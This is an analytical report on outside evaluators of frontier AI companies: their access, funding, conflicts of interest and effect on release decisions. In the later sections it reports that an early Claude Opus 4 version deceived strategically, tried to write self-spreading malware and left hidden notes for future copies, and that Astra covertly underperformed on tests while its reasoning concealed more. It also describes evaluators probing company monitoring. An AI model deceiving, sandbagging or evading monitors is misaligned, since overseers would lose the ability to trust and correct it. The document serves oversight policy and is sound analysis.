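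An evaluator that provided reassurance on demand would be unlikely to publish so many reasons to doubt its own headline figure, or to announce on the same day that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold. The right to disclose redactions also mattered, because without it readers might have assumed that the published evidence was all the evidence.

The arrangement is much weaker as a way for anyone else to check METR. Another expert might have weighed the hidden evidence differently, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can examine it. Wynne and Keepin, by contrast, were able to expose the flaw in the Austrian energy study because they could examine its models.

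To get the missing evidence, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

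The safety and commercial reasons for secrecy are hard to separate. If the speed of AI development is itself dangerous, a company has a safety reason to hide techniques that would help its rivals go faster, but it would also hide them if it only wanted to stay ahead. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public, but not from a committee that would receive it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would not help rivals unless somebody leaked it, so Anthropic's answer should show how much it objects to scrutiny as well as to publication. Commons committees can formally call for documents but have little practical means of forcing a company to hand them over.

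### Employees who talk to evaluators

Documents rarely explain everything, so evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR. Many employers would dismiss staff who passed on confidential material outside any agreed channel, and an evaluator that relied on such material could soon lose its access. But if the researchers were warning METR of a danger it had no other way to discover, their colleagues would learn from the dismissals to keep quiet.

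The open letter asks companies to let evaluators have candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but it asks for protection against retaliation only for the evaluators, not for the employees who answer their questions. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, the federal government or a suitable person inside the company, but it does not include outside evaluators among those recipients.

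### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's essay cited the banking industry as a precedent, because regulators there sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. American regulators assign teams of examiners to the largest banks full time, and some have worked inside the banks' buildings. Like the METR team at Anthropic, these examiners can see a problem as it develops instead of waiting for the bank to report it.

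Bank examiners are in a very different legal position from outside evaluators of AI. They work for public agencies. US federal law lets an examiner of a national bank investigate all its affairs and question its officers under oath, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination commits a crime. A bank cannot dismiss a troublesome examiner and carry on without one. Senior examiners generally must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised.

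Banking agencies can also use their examiners' findings to order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, remove its executives or refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. METR can ask Anthropic to fix something and can tell the public if Anthropic doesn't, but it cannot make the company delay a model.

METR has more freedom than bank examiners in one respect, because it publishes its assessments, while bank examination reports are normally confidential. But this also makes redaction more harmful in AI. When examiners keep a bank's secrets, their agency still sees the evidence and can act on it. METR has no such agency behind it, so it relies on readers such as legislators, journalists and investors to put pressure on the company, and they have to do so without the evidence Anthropic removed.

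Giving METR the legal powers of a bank examiner would solve its lack of authority, but would not guarantee that it used those powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. Supervisors' closeness to a bank can also cause problems. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, alleged that the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to change a critical finding. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit.

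### Whether METR can check Anthropic

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, too small, and present only as long as Anthropic wants it there.

Gyges argues that METR is too close to AI companies, drawing on METR's own disclosures. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects to METR's funding history and its acceptance of free model use.

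Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or a little over half a year of one person's work. That was enough to answer a fairly narrow question about the pace of research, but it would not be enough to follow everything Anthropic builds. Six people with lasting access can do more, though they still have to choose where to look and may choose wrongly.

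Gyges considers the lack of legal authority the least serious objection, but it may be the most important, because even a larger evaluator with no personal ties to Anthropic could lose its access after a harsh report. Gyges suggests that Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving a professional auditor enforceable oversight powers.

Gyges wrote in mid-September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms and seven weeks before METR's assessment appeared. Since then METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic on a point that mattered to the company, and Anthropic has not reported ending the arrangement. This counts against the idea that METR is too friendly to criticise Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if METR called for Anthropic to withdraw an important product, since METR agreed that the overall risk was low.

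Evaluators concede some of this criticism. METR wrote that its pilot with the four companies "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The open letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider oversight and public transparency, and calls for companies' obligations to be standardised and enforced. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the practice may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

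Even with more access and independence, evaluators would still have to work out how to use them. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that the results are useful. A team could read every document in a company and still lack a reliable test for the danger it was looking for. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, likewise said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

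In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, expressed similar doubts about talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but an AI evaluator often has to use judgement. Cotra therefore wants the evidence made public, so that others can examine that judgement and standards can develop from it. The November redactions removed this kind of evidence.

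Apollo Research has tried to narrow the problem by checking specific claims in its OpenAI pilot, including that training did not reward models for subverting control and that models have not attempted to subvert control during internal use. Either claim could turn out to be false, and Apollo Research has promised to report which questions it could not assess. The pilot is due to run until about March 2027.

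## Who pays outside evaluators, and what experiments on auditors show

Money can give a company influence over its evaluators, as control over access does. An evaluator might soften a finding to protect a fee, please a donor who owns shares in the company, get invited back, or keep the chance of a job there. The main evaluators handle these pressures differently, and several have published enough about their finances for outsiders to compare them.

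### Fees and free model use

METR takes no money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, including its first large grant from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED, and gifts from foundations such as Pew and Packard. The British AI Security Institute also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, or about $2 million per employee, although the pledges may cover several years.

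METR does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units companies use to measure and bill model use. Gyges calls this payment in kind, since tokens are these companies' main product and METR's supply would be worth millions of dollars. The objection is weaker for tokens METR uses to test the donor's own model, which are like a car that a manufacturer lends to a crash laboratory. Tokens for METR's general research are closer to a gift. But METR has $71 million in commitments and could buy a good deal of model use itself, though it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

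Transluce is a nonprofit and now one of OpenAI's assessors. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to charge a developer for an evaluation if both disclose the payment, including when the developer shows the result to a regulator. Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. It refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control or bar it from a line of research.

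Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the clearest case of direct payment. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would test its models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay for the evaluations directly. Anthropic conceded in its announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but neither yet existed.

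The two companies already did a lot of business together. Under a deal Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December, about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, and Accenture set up a business group built around it. By September Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators on the same day as the Accenture announcement. One of the letter's minimum conditions is that an evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the company it evaluates, which Accenture does not meet. Anthropic set out a narrower test in October, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a better claim to pass that test, because its annual revenue is around $70 billion. Even if Anthropic's entire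 $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue over the five years.

The main problem is probably Accenture's business of helping other companies adopt Claude, rather than the fee, because a report that Claude was unsafe could cost it sales. Anthropic defends the choice by arguing that a firm with many such clients knows how businesses use AI, which is true, but those clients are also the source of the conflict.

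### Donors who own shares in AI companies

In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts from their personal holdings. It received nothing from the companies themselves. Many of these donors presumably own shares in their employers, which Transluce might evaluate.

This could bias Transluce's work in either direction. Employees who give money to a safety evaluator may want it to be hard on their own employer. Transluce's largest disclosed group of donors works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which might push its work at OpenAI towards harsh findings. But an evaluator that stood to lose a third of its income would have reason to hesitate before publishing something that Anthropic's staff considered unfair. Transluce's percentages exclude gifts from people who had already left a developer, even if they kept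 their shares.

METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but it does take money from sources with less direct links. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, and it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. METR names its donors but does not list their financial holdings.

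Gyges also looks at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI risk. Its main funders have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded METR's former parent, the Alignment Research Center. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly ended this tie, but points to $10 million METR received through a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

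In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a general pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator were a nonprofit that relied on money from their investors.

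The comparison is fair about appearances, but it assumes that the donors want reassuring results. Many of them have funded warnings of an AI catastrophe for years, and officials in Washington accuse the same evaluators of being too alarmed. A donor's financial interest as a shareholder may conflict with their convictions. Bak-Coleman's network diagrams show who is connected to whom, but they do not identify a case in which a connection changed a finding.

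He anticipates part of this reply, and writes that his point concerns the structure and whether the public can trust it, not anyone's intentions. He takes his standard from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which requires staff to imagine publishing every potential conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". By that standard, a close donor matters more than a distant one, and Transluce's 32% matters more than METR's grant through RAND.

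### Past employers, future employers and spouses

People move between evaluators and AI companies in both directions. The economist Tom Cunningham joined METR from OpenAI in 2025, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Curi reported in September 2026 that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. She also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in was married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

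An evaluator's past employment at a company is hard to interpret. It may have left them with friends and shares there, or with a grievance, and it often gave them the expertise that makes them worth hiring. Hoping for a future job there has a more predictable effect, since it gives the evaluator a reason to avoid annoying the company.

The best evidence on whether evaluators favour future employers comes from finance. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated, comparing their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before moving, but not those of other companies they covered. AI evaluators usually work in teams and publish under their organisation's name, which should limit one person's influence on the results,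 though it may not limit it much in a team of two or three.

### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has tried to turn independence into specific requirements. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. The company that supplies the system must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. METR applied the standard in its report on the four-company pilot, and Transluce applied it in an evaluation of how models behave towards people with mental health problems.

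The open letter goes further. Besides ruling out other significant business, its signatories want embedded evaluators to take no payment or reward that depends on their findings, and they don't want companies to own or govern their evaluators. Several signatories run organisations that could get work under these rules, but others include Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

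Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is full of loopholes. A second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), compares it with the rules of medical and scientific journals. PNAS, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The AEF-1 checklist covers only whether staff work for the company or a direct competitor while evaluating it. Someone who resigned from the company last week, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

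He gives three examples. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No". Cunningham worked on METR's four-company pilot, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention that he had recently worked there. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote the Transluce mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o.

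Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own report, which disclosed more than the checklist required. METR had also announced Cunningham's previous job, though in a place where few readers of the risk report would look. These two cases are better evidence of a weak standard than of concealment. The Hewitt case also shows a gap in Transluce's own rules. Transluce requires its staff to report potential conflicts and bars them from evaluating a developer they work for or have a significant financial interest in, but past consulting does not automatically disqualify them.

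Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 prohibits control of the evaluator by the company under evaluation but does not expressly prohibit control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI, in April 2025. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public documents do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI might hesitate to show Goodfire anything sensitive, which is a greater danger than Goodfire flattering OpenAI. Two American heart associations have a rule that might help. When they write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but cannot vote.

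Bak-Coleman also imagines two siblings to show how the gaps can combine. The brother gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still runs it, and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. Their father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a much better-paid job, and he writes a favourable report. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts surely would if the brother took it seriously, but a checklist is meant for people who might not.

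His conclusion that these evaluations are "clearly captured" goes beyond his evidence, and METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report, published in May (METR 2026), counts against it. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both times, METR announced that they had found new vulnerabilities. Still, disclosure rules cannot remove an evaluator's fear of losing access.

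### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Arguments about evaluators' independence usually go unresolved because nobody can observe what the same evaluator would have written if someone else had paid. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan came close to observing this in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes what happened when the economists changed this arrangement.

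Their experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The economists randomly selected 240 plants to keep choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

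Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their chimney gases. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come simply from better auditors. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

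The Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid the fee and how likely auditors were to get caught, all at the same time. It therefore shows that the combination worked, but not how much of the effect came from payment. An evaluator like METR takes no fee but still needs the company to choose it, and the experiment does not show that removing the fee alone would be enough.

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their numbers were wrong. AI evaluators more often have to make an honest judgement about ambiguous evidence, so an experiment with accountants is closer to their situation. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside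 investor. Those who imagined the company as their client were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules, even though no client existed and no fee was at stake. If merely imagining a client can bias a professional's judgement, AI evaluators can't rule out bias by examining their own motives.

### Who sponsors drug trials

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on sponsorship. A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), combined 75 papers on drug and medical device research. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their own results.

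The sponsored studies looked no worse than the others on standard checks of method, and did better at keeping participants and staff from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship introduced a bias these checks did not detect. For instance, a sponsor can run its trials well but still favor its drug by comparing it with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

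The counterpart in AI is a company's control over what gets evaluated. A company that cannot edit a report may still decide which training run an evaluator examines or which danger it looks for. Every measurement in the report could then be accurate even though the evaluator never examined the most worrying part of the company.

The review is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned sponsors at random, and manufacturers may fund the drugs most likely to work. Its result for harms, which are what AI safety evaluators look for, was also too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference. Many of the sponsored trials resemble a company's own testing more than the work of a nonprofit with outside donors, so the review gives more reason to worry about system cards and paid consultants than about METR.

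### What carries over to AI

The table sets the two systems in Gujarat beside AI evaluation as it stood in late 2026.

| | Ordinary audits in Gujarat | Experimental audits in Gujarat | AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Chance | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Donors for METR and Transluce; Anthropic for Accenture |
| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, for a random sample | Nobody, as a rule |
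| What the auditor measures | Emissions against a legal limit | Emissions against a legal limit | Abilities, behaviour and company practice, mostly without an agreed limit |
| Who can act on a bad result | The state regulator | The state regulator | Mainly the company; in Europe, also the Commission |

Auditors' incentive to please whoever hires them carries over most directly to AI evaluations. It will matter more if the companies keep their early December promise to hire their own safety auditors, because each company would then choose and pay its auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system.

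Central payment would be the easiest reform to copy. Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of auditors who can do the same job. Many firms can measure emissions from a chimney, but only a few teams can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. Each new team would also need access to a company's most sensitive systems, and a company could reasonably object to giving a randomly chosen evaluator the access Anthropic gives six people from METR. Random assignment might still work for more routine tests, with a public body drawing from a list of evaluators who had passed a security check.

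Repeat measurements are the hardest part to transfer to AI. The engineering colleges could expose a false reading because the chimney was still there to measure and the amount of dust in its gas was not a matter of opinion. An AI evaluator can rerun a hacking test or a set of virology questions, but cannot as easily recheck a judgement that a company's monitoring is adequate or that AI has nearly doubled the pace of research. OpenAI has four outside assessors but has given them mostly different questions, so they are unlikely to catch one another's mistakes. Giving two of them the same question would cost more, but it would be the closest available equivalent to the colleges' visits.

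The last row of the table may explain part of the result in Gujarat. Plants that faced truthful auditors cleaned up because the regulator could punish them, and even close them. Most AI evaluators have no such regulator behind them, so better incentives could make evaluations more accurate without making the companies any more careful.

### Pooled and public money

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support evaluators and too small for the work ahead. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would bring its founding members together and provide the first money.

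If evaluators were paid from a shared pool, they would depend less on any single company. They would still depend on the industry if the companies also chose who received the money, since an evaluator known for harshness could lose all its customers at once. In Gujarat, the economists held the pool and the work was assigned by lottery. METR's $71 million suggests that the shortage of philanthropic money is uneven. METR, the best-known evaluator, has plenty, but a new one without such donors may have to sell its services to the companies.

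Governments already pay for some of this work, through the British institute and the European AI Office. Public money has its own risks, as concerns about the American testing centre's independence from the White House suggest. Bank supervision suggests a way to combine public and industry funding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets nearly all its income from mandatory fees on those banks, and a bank that dislikes an examiner cannot respond by cutting its fee.

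Banks could sometimes get around this by changing the type of licence they held, which moved them to a different regulator and deprived the old one of their fees. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, moved from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more lenient. Countrywide nearly collapsed within the year, and Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision.

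## Release decisions that test results did or did not change

An evaluation protects people only if somebody acts on a bad result. Companies have done so several times. In September 2026 OpenAI called off the launch of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. Those tests measured how the model tended to behave rather than what it was capable of. No company is publicly known to have cancelled a finished model because of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Bad results on those evaluations have usually led to extra safeguards, restricted access or a delay of a few weeks.

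### A scale of effects and a standard for crediting the test

A test result can affect a release in any of these ways, listed roughly from the least disruptive to the most:

1. No change: the company releases the model as planned.
2. Disclosure: the company publishes the result but does nothing else about it.
3. Added safeguards: the company releases the model with protections it would otherwise have left out.
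4. Restricted access: only selected customers get the model, or its most dangerous abilities.
5. Delay: the company releases the model later than it had planned.
6. Cancellation: the company never releases the model.
7. Withdrawal: a company or government takes a released model off the market.

The order is approximate, since a week's delay can cost a company less than safeguards that irritate its customers for years.

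Readers can credit a test for a release decision if the result came before the decision, the company cited it as a reason, and other motives explain the choice less well. Those other motives are usually cost, a shortage of computing power, competition or publicity. Readers can often check the dates and the stated reasons, but ruling out other motives takes judgement. For example, a company that can't afford to run a model for everyone has a reason to limit access whatever its tests found.

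### Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version for deception and sabotage. Apollo found that this version used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed and the model was not capable of causing a catastrophe. It still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

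Anthropic released a later version of the model than the one its tester had advised against releasing, though it was easy to conclude that it had overruled the tester when Fortune (2025) and others reported the advice. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its staff had already noticed much the same behaviour and attributed it largely to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions. Early versions would, for example, plan terrorist attacks when prompted. Staff changed the training several times and restored a set of training data they had accidentally left out.

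Apollo Research therefore deserves only partial credit for the repair. Anthropic also had no results from Apollo Research's tests on the final model. It judged from similar scenarios of its own that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. Repeating the original tests would have been the obvious way to check this.

The biological tests of Opus 4 had a clearer effect. Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons of mass destruction. The model had done much better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside red-teamers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, released on the same day, improved less and kept the ordinary safeguards.

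The test results best explain why one model got the extra protection and Sonnet 4 didn't, even though Anthropic had narrowed the security part of ASL-3 eight days before applying it. Publicity does not explain the difference well, since Anthropic could have advertised its caution with both models. Cost is a more plausible rival explanation. Sonnet 4 was the cheaper model and Anthropic also offered it to free users, so screening all its conversations would have been a heavier burden.

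### High ratings at OpenAI and Google

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the rating a precaution. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used other programs to monitor conversations about biology, and planned to suspend users who sought help with weapons.

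OpenAI had announced in June that it was preparing for this level, so most of the protections were ready when the rating came. If-then commitments are supposed to work this way, but the early preparation makes it hard to measure what the test contributed, because OpenAI might have used the same safeguards on its next strong model whatever the scores.

Outside testing of those safeguards had more specific effects. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that Britain's AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the biological protections of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that it had fixed problems in response. Each fix was small, but it is hard to dispute that the reports led to the fixes, since OpenAI could not have fixed a weakness it did not know about.

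Google made a similar decision that August. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning level for help with chemical and biological weapons in Google's tests, and the company released it to paying subscribers with additional protections.

OpenAI gave its first High rating for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The first public accusation under California's law concerned the same model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since. So far, a High rating at OpenAI has led to conditions on a release but has not prevented one.

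OpenAI also postponed an open-weight model for the second time in July 2025, a week before the planned launch. Anyone can download and modify such a model, and the company can't recall it. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests, in a message quoted by Analytics Insight. OpenAI then trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible, found that this version did not reach High, and released the model in August. The need to test delayed the release, and the results then allowed it. Competition may also have contributed to the delay, because Moonshot, a Chinese company, had released a strong open model the same week OpenAI announced the postponement.

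### Removing a dangerous skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had later tried to reduce hacking ability directly, by removing cyberattack material from the training of a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement.

Moonshot published the model's weights in November. People who download them can run the model without filters and train away its refusals, so making the model less skilled was one of the few precautions that could still work after publication. It may not work for long, since somebody could retrain the model on the missing material. The model scored 81%, so Moonshot also gave the public a model far better at hacking than its previous one.

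Moonshot may have removed the material because of a worrying test score, or it may have planned the removal from the start and used the test to measure the effect. The test influenced the decision only in the first case. Either way, Moonshot gave up some performance on a benchmark that AI companies like to win.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the split between Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Mythos Preview only to selected partners is the best example of a developer restricting access because of a dangerous-capability finding. Anthropic had used the model internally since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. This was the first time the company had required such a review before wide internal use. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic cited these findings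 as the reason for its decision.

In comments that InfoQ (2026) collected, some people suspected that the real motive for the restriction was marketing or the expense of offering the model widely. Several commenters recalled GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI released it in full that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

These explanations are weaker for Mythos Preview. A company short of computing power can raise its price or limit how much each customer uses, without turning most customers away. Publicity explains a dramatic announcement better than it explains giving up months of sales. The evidence of danger was also more concrete than in 2019, when OpenAI mainly feared fake news and spam. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, as Willison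 (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Willison, an independent software developer, thought the software industry needed time to prepare.

The general public waited about two months for similar abilities. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, which offered them behind strong safeguards, and kept Mythos 5 for approved organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed the Fable models to release such abilities more broadly.

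Selling two products also lets a company charge specialists and ordinary customers different prices, but a company that wanted only that would have had little reason to adopt Fable's safeguards or the data retention that came with them. The safeguards lost Anthropic some goodwill, since many users complained that they blocked too much. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and it admitted that this had real downsides with customers.

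### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the model the company later released as GPT-6 Astra. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day. The company stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

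Further tests confirmed the finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in a web browser component, all made public more recently. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

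OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical. It released the model two days later but limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. By then Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen such protections.

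It is harder to establish how much of this the evaluation caused, because OpenAI had also been dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, and presented the pause as a consequence of the Critical finding. OpenAI named both the break-in and the finding in its announcement. In September, it wrote more plainly that it had paused the training after the break-in to secure its systems.

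An accident probably prompted the training pause, while the evaluation probably prompted the restrictions on Astra itself. Either could explain why OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, until 28 August. The accident involved an unnamed model, among others, that OpenAI had not released and has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody outside the company knows whether it ever meant to sell that model, so the deactivation does not clearly count as a cancelled release.

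Politics may have contributed to OpenAI's plan to delay the release of Astra. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed security incidents and that members of Congress were pushing an "AI Kill Switch" bill. But a White House official said OpenAI had volunteered the plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

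The training pause looks more costly given OpenAI's competition with Anthropic. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue without slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might like a reputation for caution, but they would also notice a rival getting ahead. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

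The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not announced a release date, but at most four weeks passed between the first finding and the broad release.

A second set of results on the same model had much less effect. Astra underperformed in adversarial tests without being detected, and its written reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's had. Transformer quoted OpenAI's admission that it probably couldn't detect covert underperformance by the model. It also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as being very worried that Astra was already underperforming on safety work it disliked.

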